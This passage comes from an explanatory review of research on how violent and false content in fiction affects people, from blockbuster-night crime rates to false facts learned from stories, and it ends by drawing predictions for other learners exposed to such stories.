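Economists have looked for effects on actual violence. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared days when many Americans went to see violent blockbusters with other days between 1995 and 2004. For every additional million people who watched a violent film, violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight was 1.1% to 1.3% lower.

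Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. Their explanation is that these films attract people who are prone to violence and keep them in a cinema, where they drink less alcohol than they would elsewhere. They also found indirect evidence that the violence on screen made people more violent, as laboratory experiments suggest, but this effect was smaller than the effect of keeping them in the cinema. They found no effect on crime up to three weeks later, and their method couldn't measure effects over years.

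The national average may hide local differences. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, which analysed markets separately, found that violent crime rose in some, fell in others and didn't change in the rest. Both the national and local results depend on what people would otherwise have been doing. The same film might reduce assaults where people would otherwise have gone to a bar, but not where they would have gone to bed early.

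### Playing the villain

Video games let people control a killer rather than only watch one. In *Know Thy Avatar* (2014), Gunwoo Yoon and Patrick Vargas tested whether controlling a character matters. According to CNET, 194 students played a simple shooting game for five minutes as Superman, Lord Voldemort (the villain of the Harry Potter books) or a plain circle. The students then poured chocolate or chilli sauce for another person to eat.

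The students who had played Voldemort poured nearly twice as much chilli sauce as chocolate, and more chilli sauce than the other groups. Those who had played Superman poured more chocolate than the others. In a second experiment with 125 students, some played as the hero or villain and others only watched. The Association for Psychological Science's *Virtual Avatars May Impact Real-World Behavior* reports that playing had a stronger effect than watching.

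The students identified only modestly with their characters, and about equally with heroes and villains. Playing a villain may therefore affect behaviour even if the player doesn't feel much like the villain. But Voldemort is so plainly wicked that students might have guessed what the researchers expected, and pouring sauce has the same weaknesses as other laboratory measures of aggression. The experiments also tested behaviour only immediately after the game.

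The *Grand Theft Auto* experiment suggests that this kind of effect may not last. Its players spent about 35 hours controlling criminals, and Kühn and colleagues found no lasting change when they tested the players at least a day after the last session. The two results are compatible if playing a role affects people only temporarily. The results don't rule out a longer effect in someone who keeps returning to the same role, because the players could explore the city without attacking anyone and no one recorded how violent each of them was.

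### Becoming used to violence

Someone can react less strongly to violence without becoming more violent. A surgeon's pulse, for example, may barely change at the sight of blood, and that calm helps the patient. Psychologists call this weakened response desensitisation and usually measure it through physical reactions or reported sympathy for victims.

The evidence that violent media desensitises people is somewhat better than the evidence that it makes them behave aggressively. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey, 2020) found a negligible link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, but a stronger link between violent games and desensitisation. The second result is notable because Ferguson and Markey are usually sceptical of such effects. However, Kühn and colleagues found no lasting loss of empathy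 after two months of playing *Grand Theft Auto*, and they list several other studies that did not find desensitisation.

Lacko and colleagues report one result from Teng and Bushman's reanalysis in which playing more violent games came before a fall in the same person's empathy. That result was no longer significant in the version of the analysis that Lacko and colleagues say was better by Teng and Bushman's own criteria.

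Even a real loss of empathy might have little effect on behaviour. Lacko and colleagues cite reviews that put the correlation between empathy and aggression at about −0.10. Suppose this correlation exists entirely because lower empathy causes aggression, and that a year of violent games lowers a teenager's empathy by 0.1 standard deviations. The teenager's aggression would then rise by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 standard deviations, which no study of a realistic size could detect.

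### Predictions for other learners

If other learners respond to violent stories as people do, the average effect on their behaviour should be small and possibly zero. Any effect should be largest just after exposure and on tests that closely resemble the story, and smaller on later tests or measures of ordinary behaviour. The stories could change a learner's first associations, or how strongly it reacts to violence, more than they change what it does.

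Acting out a villain's part should affect a learner more than reading about or watching a villain. This prediction is less certain because it relies mainly on brief experiments with students. The same experiments suggest that playing a hero should make a learner kinder.

The effect of a violent story should also depend on what it replaces. It could improve behaviour if it replaces something worse, as violent films seem to do when they keep people out of bars, but it could do harm if it replaces examples of kindness. Any test would therefore need to specify what the story replaces. The results would be easier to interpret if someone else chose the learner's stories, because a taste for violence could not then explain both the reading and the behaviour.

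## What people come to believe from fiction

A story can change what people believe without making them more aggressive. Someone who reads a novel about a poisoner might pick up a wrong idea of how arsenic works, become more suspicious of nurses, or start to think poisoning is common. Psychologists study these effects separately, as changes in factual beliefs, attitudes and perceived norms (beliefs about what other people do and approve of). Readers easily pick up false information from stories. Their attitudes change less reliably, and their perceived norms can change while their own attitudes stay the same.

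### False facts

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. In a typical story from this research, a character says he wants to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean". When the test asks for the largest ocean, some readers answer the Atlantic instead of the Pacific.

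In *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022) measured how often this effect occurs in 72 students, who read two stories containing 24 facts. Each fact appeared in a correct version, a false version or a neutral version that didn't give the answer. After each story, the students spent five minutes on an unrelated task and then took a test, with instructions to leave a question blank rather than guess.

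| Version in the story | Gave the false answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| False | 36.5% | 21.2% |

Students were about eight times as likely to give the false answer after reading the false version as after reading the neutral one. Reading the false version also reduced their correct answers by nearly a third.

Knowing the right answer gives people little protection against errors in fiction. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) tested people's knowledge before they read stories containing errors. The errors affected answers to questions people had previously got right as much as answers to other questions, even when people had been highly confident. Studying the correct answers shortly before reading does help, but recalling them from memory does not, as the title of *Recent study,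 but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* indicates.

Readers can repeat false facts from stories even when they remember where they read them. Marsh and colleagues found that people knew they were using information from the stories, but reading a false fact also made them more likely to think they had known it all along. *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (Fazio and Marsh, 2008) found that only the older children in the study repeated errors from stories, even though they were better than the younger children at remembering which facts had come from a story.

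### Why warnings do so little

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to make readers more careful. It made no difference to warn them that the stories contained errors or to give them easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. Readers repeated fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. Even then, according to Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*, they repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. Houghton and colleagues cite another experiment in which people read more slowly and repeated more errors, so lack of time is probably not the problem. Readers seem able to check a story's claims but rarely do so without constant reminders.

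Details within the story can make readers more sceptical. In a second experiment, Houghton and colleagues had 52 students read a story narrated by a woman called Wanda. In one version she was studious and had an excellent memory, and in the other she was absent-minded and admitted that she liked to invent details. Students repeated 53% of her errors when she seemed knowledgeable and still repeated 39% when she seemed unreliable. Fantasy and science fiction settings also reduce the effect, according to earlier work that they cite.

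Houghton and colleagues' explanation for these results is that people usually store a new fact without a record of its source, and later give whichever answer comes to mind most easily. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) argues that people still keep fact and fiction apart most of the time. They can remember the source, judge whether the content is realistic, or link a memory directly to the idea of fiction. These methods should work well for a unicorn, but less well for a claim about the Atlantic that would look the same in a geography book.

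Readers can learn a story's errors without being absorbed in it. In two other experiments, people learned more errors from a plain list of sentences than from a coherent story, although they found the story more engaging. Readers may therefore be no more likely to learn false facts from fiction than from any other text they don't check.

Most of these studies test beliefs about trivia, which few readers have reason to defend, so they don't show that a novel can change someone's view of murder as easily as their answer to a question about oceans.

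### Attitudes and absorption

The best-known theory of how stories change attitudes concerns transportation, the feeling of being lost in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured it with 15 statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In most of their experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, such as that malls are unsafe. In one experiment, absorbed readers also noticed fewer false notes in the story. Green and Brock suggest that these readers were too involved to argue with it.

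The direction of cause is less certain. People who already worry about crime may find a story about a stabbing more absorbing, and this alone would produce the link. To rule this out, researchers have to change how absorbed people are. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, report that Green and Brock failed to do this in their first three experiments. In the fourth, reading instructions reduced absorption, and readers then agreed less with the story. Other researchers have had mixed results.

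Green and Brock also found that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) similarly found no difference in how 1,742 people read stories they believed to be true or invented. But *Amazing but true* suggests that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their beliefs about the world. A label might therefore affect what people take from a story even if it doesn't affect how they read it.

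Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined many experiments on persuasive stories in a 2016 meta-analysis. They found small to moderate average effects:

| Outcome | Correlation with exposure to the story | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 37 | 7,376 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 40 | 7,132 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 28 | 5,211 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 5 | 978 |

A correlation of 0.19, converted in the same way as the figures for violent games, means that about 60% of readers would agree with the story's message, compared with 40% of people who hadn't read it. That correlation is larger than most estimates of the effect of violent games on aggression. But many of the stories, unlike most thrillers, were written to persuade, often about health. The figure for behaviour is also the least certain, because it comes from only five studies. Whether the stories were fictional had no consistent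 effect on the results.

### Failed replications and mixed results

Some findings about when stories persuade people have not held up. Deborah Prentice and colleagues reported in 1997 that students accepted unsupported claims from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own. The unfamiliar setting seemed to make readers less critical. Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the study in 1999 and again found that fiction could change beliefs, but they did not find that the setting mattered.

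Other stories have failed to persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested whether *The X-Files*, a television series about government cover-ups, makes people believe in conspiracies. Participants answered questions about conspiracies either before or after watching an episode with secret alien technology, assassinations and a plot for world domination. The first study had 78 participants, and the second, which used only the last eight minutes of the episode, had 166. Neither found that watching increased belief, and a combined analysis strongly favoured no such effect.

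Nera and colleagues also describe an experiment by Slater and colleagues in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage. Slater and colleagues thought this was because Americans were already arguing about gay marriage. If so, stories should influence people most on subjects they haven't thought much about.

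A story's influence on beliefs might grow over time. In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story that contained false claims or a control story. The false claims had a larger effect on beliefs after two weeks than immediately after reading. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but had regained their usual certainty two weeks later. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from fiction. If that is right, studies that test people only on the day they read the story underestimate the effect. But the experiment was small and concerned specific claims rather than moral values.

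### Perceived norms

People often do what they think others expect of them, whatever their own opinion. In a year-long experiment in Rwanda, published in 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested whether fiction can change what people think others expect. About a dozen communities took part. They listened to radio dramas in groups, as many Rwandans did at the time, and often discussed what they heard. Some heard a drama about two villages in conflict, in which leaders stir up hatred and young people from both sides work for peace. The others heard a drama about health.

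The drama about conflict did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, including their beliefs about the causes of violence, which it was designed to teach. But it did change their sense of how people in their communities should behave, such as whether they should marry outside their own group or speak up when they disagree.

The drama about conflict also changed behaviour. At the end of the study, each group received a portable stereo and recordings of the programme to share. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to hand control of them to a local leader. Those that had followed the drama about conflict were more likely to discuss the matter and decide to manage them together. This is better evidence than questionnaire answers because people were making a real decision about something they wanted.

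The results don't show that the story alone would have had this effect. Listeners could also have learned about local norms by seeing how their neighbours reacted. There were few communities, so chance differences between them could have affected the results. Discussion doesn't always help, either. In a later study in eastern Congo, Paluck found that adding a talk show to encourage discussion of a similar drama made listeners less tolerant.

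Fiction might change norms for the worse in the same way. A drama in which everyone cheats could suggest that cheating is normal, even to a listener who disapproves of it. The Rwandan experiment didn't test this, because its drama was meant to reduce conflict.

### Whether television makes the world seem more dangerous

George Gerbner, a communication researcher, argued that television gradually shapes people's picture of society, which he called cultivation. Because violence is far more common on television than in most viewers' lives, Gerbner and colleagues asked people how likely they were to be involved in violence in a given week. One answer was close to official statistics, and a higher one was closer to television. Heavy viewers were more likely to choose the higher answer. They were also more likely to say that most people can't be trusted, which Gerbner called the "mean world" syndrome.

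A 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, covering five decades of this research, found an average correlation of about 0.11 between watching television and holding the beliefs it was expected to encourage. This is similar to the higher estimates for violent games and aggression, and here too the correlation may not be causal. People in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay at home more, watch more television and have good reason to be afraid. When Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald accounted for local crime rates in a 1979 study in Toronto, the overall link between television and fear largely disappeared. The meta-analysis shows that the correlation is widespread, but most of its studies were surveys, which can't establish that television caused the beliefs.

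Even if watching hundreds of murders on television makes someone overestimate the murder rate, it doesn't make them approve of violence. They may want longer prison sentences. But the false belief could still affect what they do, for example by leading them to carry a knife in self-defence.

### Why readers resist a story's morals

Readers of *Crime and Punishment* accept that Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker with an axe. If the narrator added that the killing was right because she was unpleasant, most would refuse to accept this even as part of the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. David Hume described it in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought readers easily forgive an old poem's mistaken ideas about the world but cannot enter into moral sentiments they find repugnant.

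It isn't obvious why readers resist a story's moral claims when they accept its invented facts. One answer is that they can't imagine a world where a cruel act is kind, because whether an act is cruel depends on what happens in it, and the author can't change that by declaring the act kind. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that readers are mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such a world. She tells a story in which twelve stops being the sum of two prime numbers. Readers can follow it even though five and seven will always make twelve, so impossibility probably isn't what stops them from imagining the moral claims either. Gendler thinks readers resist because they suspect the author of inviting them to see the real world in the same way.

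If Gendler is right, readers should resist a strange moral claim less when they have no reason to think the author is recommending it. Experiments by Shen-yi Liao and colleagues (2014) offer some support for this. Readers' acceptance of such claims depended partly on genre, and they were more willing to accept that a sacrifice was right in a myth than to accept a similar claim in a realistic story. But genre might also change what readers think is true in the story's world, as the other explanation would suggest.

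Readers mainly resist moral claims that they notice. A story can influence them less openly, by making a character charming or leaving out the victim's side. A reader of *Lolita* can reject all of Humbert Humbert's excuses and still enjoy his company. The *Law and Order* episode also seems to have shifted views on a moral question without much resistance, perhaps because many viewers already thought the death penalty acceptable.

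### Which characters influence people

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of this research, distinguishes two ways of relating to a character. In identification, people temporarily lose awareness of themselves and take on the character's perspective and goals. In wishful identification, they want to be like the character, which is most likely when the character is intelligent and attractive, as many memorable villains are. Readers can also identify with a murderer during a tense scene, hoping he hides the body in time, without wanting to be like him.

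Several studies suggest that people's view of themselves can shift towards a character. Isberner and colleagues had 77 people read or watch scenes with either determined heroines, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Cinderella. The type of heroine affected how much control people felt over their own lives, but only among those who were strongly absorbed in the scenes. In a second experiment, the researchers changed how absorbed people became by showing them good or bad reviews beforehand, and this changed the story's effect. They say the effect may be temporary.

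The evidence that such shifts change behaviour is weaker. Isberner and colleagues cite an experiment by Appel in which people did worse on a knowledge test after reading about a stupid football hooligan. His result resembles a 1998 finding that people score lower on trivia questions after thinking about hooligans than after thinking about professors. When dozens of laboratories repeated the 1998 study in 2018, they found almost no difference. They didn't use Appel's story, so their result doesn't refute his experiment, but it makes a lasting effect of this kind less likely.

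People are also drawn to characters who resemble them. In Nera and colleagues' first study, viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies tended to identify with Mulder, the believer in *The X-Files*, and the others with Scully, the sceptic. This might help explain why the episode changed so few minds, since each group had a character who agreed with it. Viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies also enjoyed the episode more, just as aggressive children may be more likely to choose violent games.

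In *Can Bad Be Good?* (2020), Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker used data from a website that compares people's personalities with those of fictional characters and had about 232,500 registered users. They found that users were also more drawn to villains such as the Joker and Darth Vader if they shared traits with them. Krause and Rucker argue that a real person who resembles us and behaves badly threatens our view of ourselves, while fiction makes the comparison feel safe.

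But people can like a villain without learning from one. A clever, ambitious person may enjoy a clever, ambitious murderer because of the traits they share, and still reject murder. Krause and Rucker measured which characters attracted people, not whether those people later behaved worse. Their results make it plausible, but don't show, that villains have more influence on people similar to them, who give them more attention and may identify with them more.

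### What to expect from other learners

If other learners resemble human readers, they should pick up false facts about poison from a novel about a poisoner more easily than the belief that poisoning is acceptable. The human evidence for this contrast is imperfect because researchers have mostly compared dull facts with moral questions on which people have strong views. A fairer test would compare an obscure fact with a minor value, such as punctuality. Still, readers picked up errors even about facts they had known with confidence, so the strength of their earlier beliefs probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

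The novel might also make poisoning seem more common or more widely accepted without making a learner approve of it. Asking only whether poisoning is wrong would miss this change. The change could still matter, since behaviour in Rwanda changed even though personal beliefs hardly did.

A villain who resembles the learner should have more influence than one who doesn't, though the human evidence is mostly about attraction to such villains, not their influence. The experiment with Wanda suggests that apparent expertise should also matter, at least for facts. If so, a character who seems to be an expert and is wrong about a dose would mislead a learner more often than a foolish character who makes the same mistake.

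A notice at the front of a book saying that its contents are invented should do little to stop a learner from absorbing its false claims. Prompting the learner to check each claim should work much better, though the learner would probably still absorb some errors.
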